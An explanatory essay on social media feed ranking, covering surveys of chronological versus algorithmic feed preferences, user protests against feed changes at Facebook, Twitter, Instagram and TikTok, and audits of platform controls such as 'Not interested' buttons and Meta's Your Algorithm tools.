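Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), an Italian report on the survey from 30 August, suggests that heavy users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to appreciate it. The cause could also run the other way, since people who like ranked feeds may spend more time on them and people who dislike them may have cut back. Age could explain part of the pattern too. Sky TG24 reports that age is strongly linked to liking chronological feeds, and younger people tend to use social media more. A single survey can show how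 opinions differ between groups, but researchers would have to follow the same people over time to find out whether heavy use changes opinions.

The split between heavy and light users helps explain how platforms and the public can both believe that most people are on their side. Suppose ten people use an app for three hours a day and 90 people use it for 20 minutes. The ten account for half the hours. Measuring time spent gives each of them nine times the weight of a light user, while a survey counts everyone once. If heavy users lean towards ranking, the platform's data will show more support for ranking than a poll would, even if everyone's behaviour perfectly matches their wishes.

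Answers also depend on whether people have to choose between options. In March 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 American adults to rate several ways of ordering posts. Seventy-six percent said chronological order was a good idea and 48 percent said the same of ordering by an algorithm, so at least 24 percent approved of both. In the full results, *Social Media Preferences*, 41 percent called chronological order "very good", compared with 15 percent for an algorithm.

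In the same poll, 66 percent approved of personalised recommendations. This could mean that people like what algorithms do but dislike the word "algorithm". It could also mean that they want a main feed in time order and recommendations somewhere else, since 78 percent liked the idea of a separate section for discovering new posts.

The six-country survey at first appears to show the opposite. In October and November 2022, researchers asked 6,217 people in Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States which option they would prefer for their social media feeds.

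| Option | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Recommendations based on what they had watched or read before | 37.8% |
| Recommendations based on the choices of similar users | 18.1% |
| Posts presented randomly | 19.4% |
| "I don't know" | 24.7% |

*Contesting personalized recommender systems* concludes that about a fifth of users would opt out of personalisation. But the only way to opt out in the survey was to choose random posts, which hardly anyone asks for and which lack the ease of catching up that people like about time order. The share who would choose a chronological feed of accounts they follow is therefore probably higher than the survey's 19.4 percent.

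People were more likely to choose random posts if they worried about privacy, distrusted social media or knew more about how algorithms select posts. Those with a favourable view of recommendations were much less likely to. Older people and lighter users chose random posts more often, which fits the American pattern. Germans were more likely to choose them than the average respondent, and Brazilians were less likely. People who saw greater risks in social media were no more likely to choose random posts once the researchers had allowed for these other differences, perhaps because someone can think that social media harms society and still want their own feed personalised.

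One complaint about stated wishes is that they are uninformed. If people who know more about algorithms are keener to opt out, ignorance may be reducing the number who say they want to. The survey can't prove this, because people who already dislike algorithms may be more likely to learn about them.

All these surveys record intentions, which people often don't act on. Before the 2023 experiment on X, 24 percent of participants used the chronological tab, compared with the 46 percent of Americans who now say they prefer such feeds. The groups and years differ, so this gap is only suggestive. Some people may say they want a chronological feed but find it dull when they get it. Others may never have looked for the tab, or may have tired of switching to it.

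Letting people choose after they have tried both feeds would avoid several of these problems. A platform could give people a few weeks on each feed, ask which one they wanted to keep, and leave it in place until they changed it. Their answer would be based on experience, and they would give it at a calm moment rather than in the middle of an argument.

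## Why people object when a feed changes

Companies usually introduce a new feed by moving everyone to it, sometimes after a short optional period. Users often protest, and they tend to combine four complaints: the new feed is worse, it is unfamiliar, nobody asked for it, and nobody can tell how it works. Each complaint calls for a different response. A company can fix a bad feed, wait for people to get used to an unfamiliar one, offer a choice to people who resent not having one, and let outsiders check how the feed ranks posts when people don't trust it.

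| Complaint | Evidence that it is the real cause | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The feed is worse | People name a specific loss, still report it months later, and stop when the company fixes it | Objections fade although the company has fixed nothing |
| It is unfamiliar | Objections fade within weeks without any concession | People who never used the old feed object too |
| Nobody asked | Objections fall when people get a choice, even if most of them keep the new feed | People with an easy way back object just as much |
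| Nobody can tell how it works | Objections fall when outsiders can check the rule, even if the feed stays the same | A credible explanation makes no difference |

One person can have all four complaints, and an angry comment seldom shows which matters most. People's behavior over the following months is usually better evidence, especially if the company changes only one thing.

### Facebook's News Feed, 2006

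When Facebook launched News Feed in September 2006, Ben Parr, a student at Northwestern University, started the protest group Students Against Facebook News Feed. Parr wrote that very few people wanted everyone "automatically knowing what we update", and called the feature "too creepy, too stalker-esque", according to Internet News' *Facebook Faithful Protest Changes*. The group had 284,000 members by 6 September, according to The Harvard Crimson, and more than 745,000 by the morning of 8 September, according to Time. Hagen reported in Pepperdine University's student newspaper that the protesters wanted at least to be able to remove themselves from the feeds.

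Zuckerberg first replied, "Calm down. Breathe. We hear you." Three days after the launch he apologised, writing that Facebook had explained the new features badly and done even worse at giving people control of them. Internet News' *Facebook Fixes Feed Problem* reported that new settings let people stop the feed from announcing actions such as adding a friend, commenting on a photo or changing their relationship status. Facebook kept News Feed, and Time reported that the site's membership had grown every day since the launch. Ten years later, Fortune quoted Zuckerberg as saying that "we kind of take it for granted".

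The evidence that people got used to Facebook's feed is weaker than it seems. Facebook gave the protesters part of what they wanted within days, so nobody knows whether they would have got used to the original version. The growing membership also included newcomers who had never used Facebook without the feed.

The protesters had also suffered a real loss of privacy. Everything in News Feed was already on people's profiles, but friends had to go and look for it. Now the feed announced small changes in someone's life to their friends. The security expert Bruce Schneier treated the episode as a lesson in privacy in *Lessons From the Facebook Riots* (2006). The case is a poor guide to later protests about ranking, because most of the anger was about how the feed displayed people's own lives, and little of it was about how well the feed ordered the posts they read.

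The size of the group is also hard to interpret. Saylor Academy, in a textbook chapter on Facebook, points out that when someone joined the protest, News Feed showed this to their friends with a link to join. Joining took less than a minute. The figure of 745,000 therefore partly measures how well the new feed spread things.

### Twitter and #RIPTwitter, 2016

On 5 February 2016, BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter would introduce an algorithmic timeline as soon as the following week. Users responded with the hashtag #RIPTwitter. The next day Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, wrote that the company "never planned to reorder timelines next week". The Next Web (2016) pointed out that this did not rule out a later change. Twitter introduced the optional "best Tweets first" setting on 10 February.

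For *Algorithms ruin everything* (2017), DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz collected 102,827 English-language tweets with the hashtag from those first days. They classified about 10,000 by hand and the rest with software. Of the hand-classified tweets, 68 percent were negative and fewer than 1 percent were positive. The table shows the main reactions and the complaint each most resembles.

| Reaction | Share of reactions | Closest complaint |
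|---|---|---|
| Anger without specifics | 31.2% | Could be any |
| Twitter will lose something specific, such as live coverage of events | 12.8% | Worse |
| Twitter is copying another platform, usually Facebook | 11.9% | Worse or unfamiliar |
| Resigned to the change | 8.9% | Could be any |
| Attached to Twitter as it is | 4.7% | Unfamiliar |
| Twitter is ignoring what users asked for, such as an edit button | 4.2% | Nobody asked |

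DeVito and colleagues conclude that people were mainly reacting to a threat to their expectations. This explanation fits the tweets, but it doesn't distinguish objections to a worse feed from objections to an unfamiliar one, since it covers both a football fan who needs live updates and someone who dislikes any change. The timing is more informative, because nearly everyone who tweeted was objecting to a feed they had never used and so was predicting that it would be worse.

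The users' prediction proved more accurate than the paper suggests, because by 2023 Twitter opened on a ranked feed full of recommended posts. DeVito and colleagues describe the BuzzFeed report as false and note that the feared "algorithmic apocalypse" never came, which was fair in 2017.

Transport for London, which runs the city's public transport, made a more concrete complaint. On 11 February it said the change had affected its ability to deliver real-time updates reliably, and that it would post fewer minor alerts (Fortune, 2016). A delay warning doesn't help a passenger who sees it after the train has left. But the setting was a day old and still optional, so Transport for London can't have had much evidence of its effect. Still, letting each reader opt out didn't solve the agency's problem, because it couldn't choose for its followers.

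Mike Jahr, an engineering manager at Twitter, wrote that people who used the new timeline tended to tweet and retweet more, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *To keep the network growing, Twitter revamps people's timelines*. If those people had chosen to try it, they may have been keener users to begin with.

### Instagram's two retreats, 2018 and 2022

Instagram set off a similar protest in March 2016 when it announced that it would rank its feed, but it went ahead with the change. *#RIPINSTAGRAM*, a study of 8,645 comments on Twitter and Instagram, found four main themes. People objected that algorithms were gaining too much power and that users were losing the right to decide for themselves. They also expected the feed to serve commercial interests and to favour whatever was already popular.

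Two years later, Instagram made some concessions. On 22 March 2018, it said newer posts would be more likely to appear near the top of the feed. It was also testing a "New Posts" button, because people disliked losing their place when the feed refreshed by itself. Meyer (2018), in *Instagram Tweaks Its Feed to Show Newer Posts First Again*, called this an acknowledgement that the ranking had not been based on all the right factors.

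Instagram fixed two faults that users had described precisely, but it kept its ranked feed and so didn't concede that ranking was a mistake. Users were still making at least one of these complaints, about old posts, after two years, so unfamiliarity with the feed is a poor explanation for it.

Meyer also mentions that Snapchat outraged its users earlier in 2018 by separating ordinary people's posts from those of celebrities and brands. The change seemed to address a common complaint, that brands crowd out people's friends, so either Snapchat carried it out badly or many people objected simply because the app had changed.

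In July 2022 Instagram users protested against recommended posts, an emphasis on video and a full-screen design that resembled TikTok. The celebrity Kylie Jenner shared a petition to "Make Instagram Instagram again". Mosseri defended the changes in a video on 26 July, but by 29 July he had agreed to phase out the full-screen design and temporarily reduce recommendations (Hearing, 2022, *Instagram admits it has been feeding us too many mediocre videos*).

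Mosseri accepted that parts of the new feed were worse. He said that people were frustrated with the design and that "the usage data isn't great". He also said that recommended posts from unfamiliar accounts should delight people, and that this wasn't happening often enough. At least one prominent critic, the streamer Nadeshot, did not object to recommendations themselves. He complained that he now had two TikToks, and called the real TikTok's algorithm "far superior" at finding things worth watching.

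The retreat on recommendations was brief. That same week Zuckerberg said they made up about 15 percent of people's Facebook and Instagram feeds and would reach 30 percent by the end of 2023. Instagram later went well beyond 30 percent. Perhaps the recommendations improved or people got used to them. Mosseri had promised better recommendations, which addressed the complaints of people who found them mediocre but not of people who had never wanted them.

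### TikTok's new American owners, 2026

On 22 January 2026, a joint venture whose investors include the software company Oracle took control of TikTok's American business. ByteDance kept a minority stake and still owns the recommendation algorithm, which the new company planned to retrain on American users' data under Oracle's supervision. Many users distrusted the arrangement because Larry Ellison, who leads Oracle, is an ally of President Trump.

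Three days later a power outage at a data centre disrupted the service. Videos failed to upload, and some creators saw zero views on videos that people had watched. Users accused TikTok of suppressing posts about immigration raids, about Alex Pretti, a protester shot dead in Minneapolis, and about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. California's governor announced a review. Fortune (2026) reported that some creators urged people to move to UpScrolled, an app built by a former Oracle employee.

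In *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (Good Authority, 2026), eight academics tested the accusations of political censorship. They tracked public posts containing political keywords such as "ice", "trump" and "epstein", and compared them with posts containing "recipe" and "oscar". On 25 January, posts on every topic fell to almost zero, then soon recovered. Total views followed a similar pattern. Political censorship should have affected the political topics more, so an outage explains the data better.

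The academics couldn't rule out subtler changes. TikTok might have hidden a few posts, or reduced anti-Trump posts while promoting pro-Trump ones that used the same keywords. A TikTok spokeswoman said the algorithm had not changed, but Benjamin Guinaudeau, one of the academics, said of such statements, "we can't verify it" (NHPR, *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary*, 2026).

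This case comes closest to isolating the complaint that nobody can tell how a feed works. People believed the rule had changed when it probably hadn't, and the company's denial was of little use because outsiders couldn't check it. But the feed did get worse for a while. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that users were seeing the same videos repeatedly, including some they had marked "not interested". Distrust of the owners also mattered, and the same opaque system might have caused less alarm under different owners.

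Relatively few people left TikTok. The research firm Sensor Tower found that people deleted the app 130 percent more often between 22 and 26 January than in the previous 30 days, but that daily users rose by 2 percent, according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *TikTok faces app deletions, censorship claims and glitches*. Digital Watch's *User activity stabilises as TikTok recovers from transition disruption* reported that another firm, Similarweb, recorded a fall from about 92 million daily users to between 86 and 88 million, then a recovery to over 90 million. The firms disagree about whether daily use rose or fell, perhaps because they measured different days, but even Similarweb's figures show a drop of no more than 7 percent.

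### What people believe about ranking

People who can't see how a feed works tend to develop folk theories, informal explanations that guide how they use it. Some have no theory because they don't know the feed is filtered. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues described Facebook users in this position in a 2015 paper whose title quotes one of them: *"I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]"*. These users may take missing posts as a sign that a friendship is weak. They have no reason to protest the filtering, so a lack of complaints doesn't always mean that people approve of a feed.

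In a follow-up study in 2016, Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users before, during and after showing them alternative versions of their feeds. *First I “like” it, then I hide it* reports ten folk theories about how Facebook chose posts. Some participants thought it favoured people they interacted with, others that it balanced different types of friends, and others that it chose at random.

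When participants could configure whose posts they saw, many decided that Facebook's algorithm was pretty good and that there was little to change, according to notes on a later talk by Karrie Karahalios in Joho the Blog's *[liveblog][PAIR] Karrie Karahalios* (2017). This is some of the best evidence that secrecy and lack of choice cause part of the resentment, because people came to approve of a feed that they had left mostly as it was. However, the study involved only a small number of people in a laboratory, and they may have been polite about a tool that the researchers had just shown them.

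Protesters rarely explain how they think ranking works. In the #RIPTwitter sample, 23 percent of tweets contained a folk theory of any kind, and only about 7 percent suggested how the software might choose posts, for example by popularity, by relevance to the reader or by what suited Twitter. Tweets were limited to 140 characters, however, so they are a poor measure of what people knew. People with more specific theories tended to make more specific complaints. Understanding the ranking may help people say what is wrong, or people who already know what they could lose may look for a theory to explain it.

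*Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms* (DeVito, 2021), a study of LGBTQ+ users, found that these theories go out of date. Platforms keep changing, so people must keep revising their ideas about them. Someone who carefully learned the value of a reply on X in August 2026 could have been wrong about it by December.

Folk theories also change what people do. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people avoided posts they would otherwise have engaged with, for fear of changing their recommendations. The fear is reasonable, since ranking systems do use engagement, but people can't tell how much one video counts. Someone who would enjoy a baking video now and then may skip them all to avoid being shown too many. The software then records a lack of interest in baking. Some behaviour is an attempt to manage the algorithm, which is another reason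 to be careful about inferring tastes from it.

Many TikTok users believe that the "Not Interested" button doesn't work. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit using accounts set up by researchers, points out that a button can have a measurable effect and still do less than users expect. In that case, users would be wrong that the button has no effect, but their complaint would still be fair.

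### Creators and their reach

A new ranking rule can cut the income of people who earn a living from their posts. Suppose a photographer's posts each reach 30,000 people, and a ranking change reduces this to 20,000. If brands pay according to reach, the photographer loses a third of the income from brands. Followers who no longer see the photographs may not notice, or may prefer what they see instead. The lost views go to other creators, who have no reason to complain.

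Creators' protests are therefore good evidence that a change has drawbacks, but weak evidence that it has made the feed worse for readers. The 2022 petition spread partly through celebrities with huge followings, who stand to lose if recommended posts take up more of the feed. They may also have disliked the new feed as readers, as many of their followers did.

*Attached to “The Algorithm”*, by Register, Qin and colleagues, uses the term "algorithmic precarity" for the insecurity of depending on a system like Instagram's. An employee whose pay falls can usually find out why, but a creator whose view count falls may not be able to tell whether the cause is a weaker post, a new ranking rule, a hidden penalty or a technical fault. During TikTok's outage, for example, a broken counter looked the same as censorship.

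People who already expect unfair treatment are more suspicious of feed changes. *Instagram versus Women of Color* (2024), a study of protests against Instagram's algorithm changes, describes a belief among creators that platforms apply their rules unfairly and make some content less visible. A creator can't test this without comparable figures for many other accounts. The platform has those figures, and publishing them would answer creators' suspicion better than a general assurance of fairness.

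Creators can also protect themselves by working on several platforms, and the brands that pay them seem to be doing the same. On Collabstr, a marketplace for influencer advertising, campaigns focused on TikTok fell by 48 percent in a year, while campaigns not tied to one platform rose by 133 percent, according to EMARKETER's *Trust in TikTok's growth and algorithm sways after US transition*. The dispute over TikTok's new owners may speed up this shift, but it can't explain much of a trend measured over a full year.

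### Is protest only habit?

People who dismiss these protests have some good evidence. Twitter users protested a new feed before trying it, Snapchat users objected to a change that many critics of feeds would have welcomed, and most people on Facebook and TikTok carried on as before. Minda Smiley, an analyst at EMARKETER, recalled that TikTok users had flocked to the Chinese app RedNote a year earlier to protest a possible ban, but that this hadn't lasted.

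People can keep using a feed without coming to like it, and some #RIPTwitter users were resigned to the change from the start. Low opt-out rates don't prove that users prefer a ranked feed either. Fortune (2016) noted that many Facebook users had stayed with ranking because the opt-out setting was hard to find.

Habit is a less convincing explanation in the cases where companies gave way, although companies may also give way to end bad publicity. That could explain the changes to Facebook's privacy settings and Instagram's changes in 2018, since neither required the company to give up much. Instagram's 2022 retreat is stronger evidence because Mosseri cited usage data, and he had no obvious reason to make his own product look unsuccessful. Even so, people may use a new design less until they have learned it. Instagram would have had to keep some people on the full-screen feed for several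 months to find out whether the drop lasted.

Habit probably explains much of why these protests start quickly and soon die down, but it doesn't explain why people were still asking Instagram for newer posts after two years. It also doesn't address the complaint that companies didn't ask users first. Someone who has grown to like a new feed can still think the company should have let them decide. Zuckerberg conceded much the same in 2006 when he apologised for giving people too little control.

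## What counts as control, and whether platform settings provide it

Companies have been answering complaints about feeds with promises of control since Zuckerberg's apology in 2006. In the introduction to Meta's *User Control*, a list of settings updated in March 2026, the company writes that it wants people to be "in charge of the types of content you'd like to see". A setting gives a reader that kind of control to the extent that it passes five tests:

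1. Using it changes which posts appear, or their order.
2. It covers the thing the reader wants to change.
3. Its effect lasts as long as the reader intended.
4. The reader can see what it has done.
5. The reader can undo it.

Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, gives an example useful for all five. A user's friend is waiting for test results for a serious illness, and for two weeks the user watches everything about the illness. The results are reassuring and the user moves on, but the feed may keep showing content about it.

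Suppose the reader finds a button marked "less of this". It fails the first test if the feed doesn't change, and the second if it can reduce health videos in general but not specifically those about this illness. It fails the third if the videos return within a week, and the fourth if the reader can't tell whether the button worked or people just posted less about the illness. It fails the fifth if the reader can't get the videos back when another friend falls ill.

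Influence is weaker than control. Every like, pause and irritated reply affects a feed, so every reader has some influence, often without meaning to.

Transparency and consent are both different from control. X publishes its weights, so readers can find out how much a reply counts, but they can't change it. Muting a word, on the other hand, gives control even to someone who has no idea how ranking works. A person who accepts an app's terms may have consented to learned ranking without getting any say in what it picks. In 2016, Twitter turned ranking on without asking its users, but they could turn it off, so they had some control without having consented.

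People can also feel in control when they aren't. Suppose an app adds a slider labelled "fewer arguments" just before an election but doesn't connect it to anything. Arguments die down after the vote, as they would have anyway, and many people who moved the slider conclude that it works. Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues found a similar effect in *The Illusion of Control* (2018). People were more satisfied with an experimental feed when it came with settings, whether the settings worked or behaved randomly. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves.

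To show that a control works, a company therefore has to compare the feeds of people who use it with the feeds of similar people who don't. Reporting that people like the control isn't enough.

### From likes to resets

The table applies the five tests to six common controls. The entries are generalisations, since the same button can work differently in two apps.

| Control | Changes the feed? | What it covers | How long it lasts | Visible effect? | Can the reader undo it? |
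|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | Usually a little | Posts the software considers similar | Unclear | No | Partly; later posts may already reflect it |
| "Not interested" | Yes, by amounts that vary widely | One post and others like it | Often until the reader watches similar posts | Rarely | Partly |
| Keyword mute | Yes | Posts containing the word | Usually until the reader removes it | Fairly easy to check | Yes |
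| Reset | Yes | All inferred interests at once | Relearning starts immediately | Yes, at first | Not on Instagram |
| Topic list | Yes, according to the companies | Topics the software recognises | Varies | Partly, through the list and labels | The reader can edit the list |
| Plain-language request | Yes, according to the companies | Whatever the platform accepts | A few days on Threads | Partly, through labels | The reader can usually change the request |

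Keyword mutes give users the most control because they filter out matching posts, whatever the algorithm predicts the user will like. But they only remove posts that contain the muted word, so a football fan who mutes a team's name to avoid the score will still see a photo of the scoreboard.

TikTok introduced Smart Keyword Filters in 2025, which block related words as well as the ones a user enters. Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* reports that someone who filters out "remodeling" also stops seeing "renovation". The filter catches more of what the user wants to avoid, but the user can no longer be sure what it removes, because the software decides which words are related.

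A reset is the bluntest control. Meta's *Reshape Your Instagram With a Recommendations Reset* (2024) presents it as a fresh start for recommendations in Explore, Reels and the main feed. In the illness example, the reader would lose the unwanted videos along with everything the software had learned about their hobbies. EMARKETER's *Instagram announces feature to change content recommendation algorithms* says a reset is permanent, so a reader who regretted it would have to wait for the software to relearn their interests. The article also says the reset is unlikely to erase the data Meta uses to personalise advertisements.

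Trattner argues that someone who removes one inferred interest wants the software to stop rebuilding that interest but keep learning about their other interests. A good control would also let users adjust the source, subject and style of coverage separately. A reader might want to keep following a local newspaper, including its reports on floods, but see fewer disaster videos from strangers.

### Topic lists and requests in plain language

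In the past year or so, several platforms have started to let people name what they want in their feeds. Language models made this easier. Embeddings represent content as unlabelled numbers, which gave users little they could adjust. Mosseri explains in a June 2026 essay, copied by Civic Tech Field Guide, that language models can now describe clusters of similar content in words. For example, a cluster can appear on a user's screen as "rescue dogs".

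Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes the first of Meta's new tools, Your Algorithm. It shows an AI-written summary of a user's inferred interests and lets them ask for more or less of a topic or type in a new one. Social Media Today dates the first test to October 2025. The table shows how similar tools have spread.

| Tool | Introduced | What the reader does | Promised effect |
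|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: Your Algorithm | Reels, December 2025; Explore, April 2026; main feed, June 2026 | Edits a list of topics | Recommendations change in all three places |
| Threads: Dear Algo | February 2026 | Makes a request in a public post | The feed changes for three days |
| Threads: Your Algo | June 2026 | Makes a request privately | The feed changes for one, three or seven days |
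| Facebook: Your Algorithm | Plain-language version, October 2026 | Edits a list or writes a request | Recommendations can change within the same session |
| TikTok: Manage Topics | 2024 | Moves sliders for broad topics such as sports or food | More or less of a topic, but not its complete removal |

X has no exact equivalent among the controls in its published code, which include muted words, the "not interested" button and topics a reader can follow. Tubefilter (2025) reported in December that X was planning a tool that would take requests through its chatbot, Grok.

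According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), people can repost someone else's Dear Algo request to apply it to their own feed. This makes it easy to try another person's preferences. A public post is a bad place to ask for fewer videos about an illness, but the private version of Dear Algo solves that problem.

Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reports that Facebook users who press "Interested" or "Not interested" on a post may now also get a follow-up question about what they liked or disliked. Their answers could supply reasons that a click leaves out, for example that they like a comedian but are tired of clips from one particular show.

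### How a request enters the ranking

A platform can use a reader's request to filter posts, to adjust their scores, or as one more piece of evidence about the reader, and the button may look the same in all three cases.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feed shows every post scoring above 0.30, and that illness videos score 0.50 for the reader in Trattner's example. When the reader asks for fewer of them, the software halves their scores to 0.25 and they disappear. A month later the reader watches several news reports about a new treatment, and the model's score for illness videos rises to 0.70. Half of that is 0.35, so the videos return even though the request is still in force, whereas a filter would have kept them out at any score.

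If a platform treats a "not interested" click only as evidence of a user's preferences, the click can gradually lose its effect. The model combines it with hundreds of views and likes, and later behaviour can outweigh it. When the unwanted videos return, the user can't tell whether the request expired, was outweighed by other signals or never worked.

The companies' descriptions mostly suggest that these settings adjust a feed's ranking or give it evidence about what users want. Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022) introduced the buttons now called "Interested" and "Not interested", which temporarily raise or lower the scores of a post and others like it. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* promises only that the software "will attempt" to filter out similar content when someone marks a post "Not Interested". Trattner notes that Facebook's software combines written requests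 with its existing signals.

*Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) adds that Facebook gives a newly added interest extra weight for a limited period. Some boost is sensible, because a topic the reader has never engaged with would otherwise tend to rank low. After that period, the reader's behaviour presumably matters more, so someone who asks for long articles and then scrolls past them could stop seeing them.

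Threads has the clearest time limits, but they apply only to the request. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, said in Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* that the feed should change soon after Threads approves a request, ideally within minutes, and that posts shown because of the request carry a label. He added that engaging with many of those posts "should teach the main algo" to keep showing such content. A user who asks for basketball during a three-day tournament, and watches a lot of it, may therefore keep getting it for much longer than they intended.

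Platforms do better on the fourth test with these labels. Instagram also marks recommended posts that come from a reader's listed interests, using labels such as "From Running". Labels work less well for requests to see less of something, because a post that isn't shown can't carry a label. A platform could instead report that it held back 40 posts about a topic that week and let the reader look through them.

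Threads users also can't find out how much their requests affect their feeds. PPC Land's *meta lets threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* found that Meta hadn't disclosed how it weighs a Dear Algo request against other signals, or whether a second request overrides the first. Someone who asks for more baseball on Monday and less sport on Tuesday has to guess how the feed will change.

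Trattner reasonably proposes that a reader's choice to pause or remove a topic should hold for its stated duration, whatever they watch in the meantime, while a softer "show less" can keep adapting as long as its meaning is clear. With fixed rules, a reader may forget an old exclusion and miss posts they would now enjoy. Letting readers pick an end date and see all active exclusions in one place would address this fairly well. Software also misclassifies posts, so even a strict exclusion will let some through. The app could show how it has interpreted a request and let the reader correct it.

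### Asking for posts from followed accounts

When Your Algorithm reached Instagram's main feed in June 2026, it let users request topics such as "parenting humor" but not people. An Engadget reporter typed "posts from people I follow" and got the message "no results found" (*You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*). Mosseri said Instagram was working on requests for people, moods and types of content.

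Later that month he previewed easier ways to reach the tool. The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026) reported that the most popular replies were requests for posts from accounts users followed. Hutchinson (2026) noted in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* that the experiments didn't address some of users' biggest requests. The criticism still seemed to hold in November, when Trattner described Instagram's tool as a set of topic controls.

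Instagram has a separate Following feed, and Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* describes a "Latest" option on tablets that shows followed accounts' posts in time order without recommendations. The criticism is therefore about the main feed. Someone who wants mostly friends' posts and an occasional stranger's has to move between two feeds, neither of which provides that mixture.

The obstacle to letting readers limit posts from strangers is unlikely to be technical. Platforms already record whom each person follows, which is much easier to establish than whether a video is about parenting humour. Any platform that applies a multiplier to strangers' scores, like the one in X's code, could let readers adjust it with a slider. At one end, they would see almost nothing from strangers, and at the other they would get the usual mixture.

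Mosseri's explanation is again that friends post less in public. He wrote that a feed in which one friend in fifty posts something polished "isn't interesting". That may justify the default setting, but it doesn't explain why a reader who disagrees can't change the mix.

Commercial interest is another possible explanation. Ammon News describes customisation as a way for platforms to boost engagement by showing people what they are most likely to consume. A request to see rescue dogs serves that goal, but asking for fewer recommendations may shorten visits. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* noted that people can't use Your Algorithm to see fewer advertisements either. These limits fit the commercial explanation but don't prove it. The planned requests for people would be a good test. Researchers have already built tools on Bluesky that accept broader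 requests.

### What audits of the buttons have found

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, ran the best-known audit of feed controls, published in 2022 as *Does This Button Work?* More than 22,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube, and Mozilla randomly assigned them to groups. In each of four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube a different kind of feedback. In a control group, it sent none.

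The extension recorded about 568 million recommendations. Research assistants judged whether pairs of rejected and later recommended videos were similar. Mozilla then trained a model on their judgements to assess the remaining pairs. The table shows how many unwanted recommendations each kind of feedback prevented, compared with the control group.

| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
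|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

The most effective button, which rejects a channel, is also the clearest because it specifies what the viewer doesn't want. A viewer who presses "not interested" might be rejecting the subject, the presenter or a video they have already seen.

A year later, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) found the same button much more effective. The researchers used automated accounts that first watched many videos on one topic and then repeatedly used one method to try to get rid of it. "Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88 percent of the topic's recommendations from the homepage. But none of the methods had much effect on the recommendations shown next to a video while it was playing.

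The figures of 11 and 88 percent don't necessarily conflict. Mozilla's volunteers had long, varied viewing histories and pressed the button when they felt like it. The second study's automated accounts had short histories dominated by one topic and pressed it repeatedly. Mozilla also checked whether later recommendations resembled a rejected video, while the second study counted videos on a topic. The button probably works well for a persistent user with a simple profile, and much less well for someone who presses it occasionally after years of watching. YouTube may also have changed its software between the studies.

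The most recent of these audits, *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, examines TikTok. Researchers at Northeastern University built tools to automate the mobile app, because most earlier audits had used the website. They trained accounts to receive videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting, then copied each account by replaying its history. Because the copies started with the same history, the researchers could treat them differently and attribute differences in their feeds to the treatment.

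In the second phase, some copies skipped every video. Others watched the videos on their topic and then marked them "Not Interested". Each account went through 200 videos, and the researchers repeated the experiment five times for each topic. Both methods reduced the unwanted videos. The button usually worked better than skipping, even though the accounts using it had also watched the videos, which TikTok normally treats as a sign of interest. However, the button is hard to find, because a user has to open the "Share" menu or press and hold the video.

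In the third phase, some of the accounts stopped rejecting their topic and began watching videos about it again. The topic soon dominated many of their feeds, more often when it was cooking or fitness than when it was sports betting. This is a demanding version of the third test, because the accounts watched every relevant video in full. TikTok could reasonably treat that as a change of mind, and a user who had become interested in cooking again would welcome the result.

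The same flexibility is a problem for someone trying to avoid a topic. The researchers chose fitness partly because fitness videos can promote extreme dieting, and betting because it is linked to addiction. In the snack bowl model, the reflective self presses "Not Interested" on Sunday and the impulsive self watches three videos on Thursday night. If watching those videos cancels the earlier instruction, the button fails when the person needs it. A lock with a fixed duration would suit this person better than a more sensitive button.

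None of these audits covers Meta's newer tools, but the same methods would work on them. Researchers could give two identical accounts the same history, have one ask for fewer posts about a topic, and count those posts until well after the request was supposed to end. Trattner suggests checking whether an excluded topic returns early and whether "show less" reduces its frequency against a suitable baseline. A good result would show that the control works as described, but other studies would be needed to show that it improves mental health or reduces polarisation.

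### Why so few people use optional settings

Companies rarely publish how many people use their feed controls. The best available figures come from documents released in American lawsuits and concern safety tools for minors. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares those documents with the risk assessments that Meta and TikTok published in Europe. Tools such as screen-time limits, break reminders and parental controls often reached fewer than 2 percent of minors. Meta correctly predicted that 99 percent of teenagers would not use an optional break reminder.

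These figures may be a poor guide to how adults use topic lists. Teenagers have little reason to turn on a tool that interrupts something they enjoy, whereas asking for more videos about dogs is pleasant. The documents also come from cases against the companies, and not all of them have been released yet. But they show that a company can offer many settings while knowing in advance that hardly anyone will use them.

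One explanation is that most people don't care enough. Many are satisfied with their feeds, and others may find it easier to scroll past a bad post than to open a menu. People also use feedback buttons in the feed itself much less than likes. Meta (2022), which trained models on "Show more" and "Show less", said that these new buttons gave it fewer data points than likes and other interactions, which supply billions of examples.

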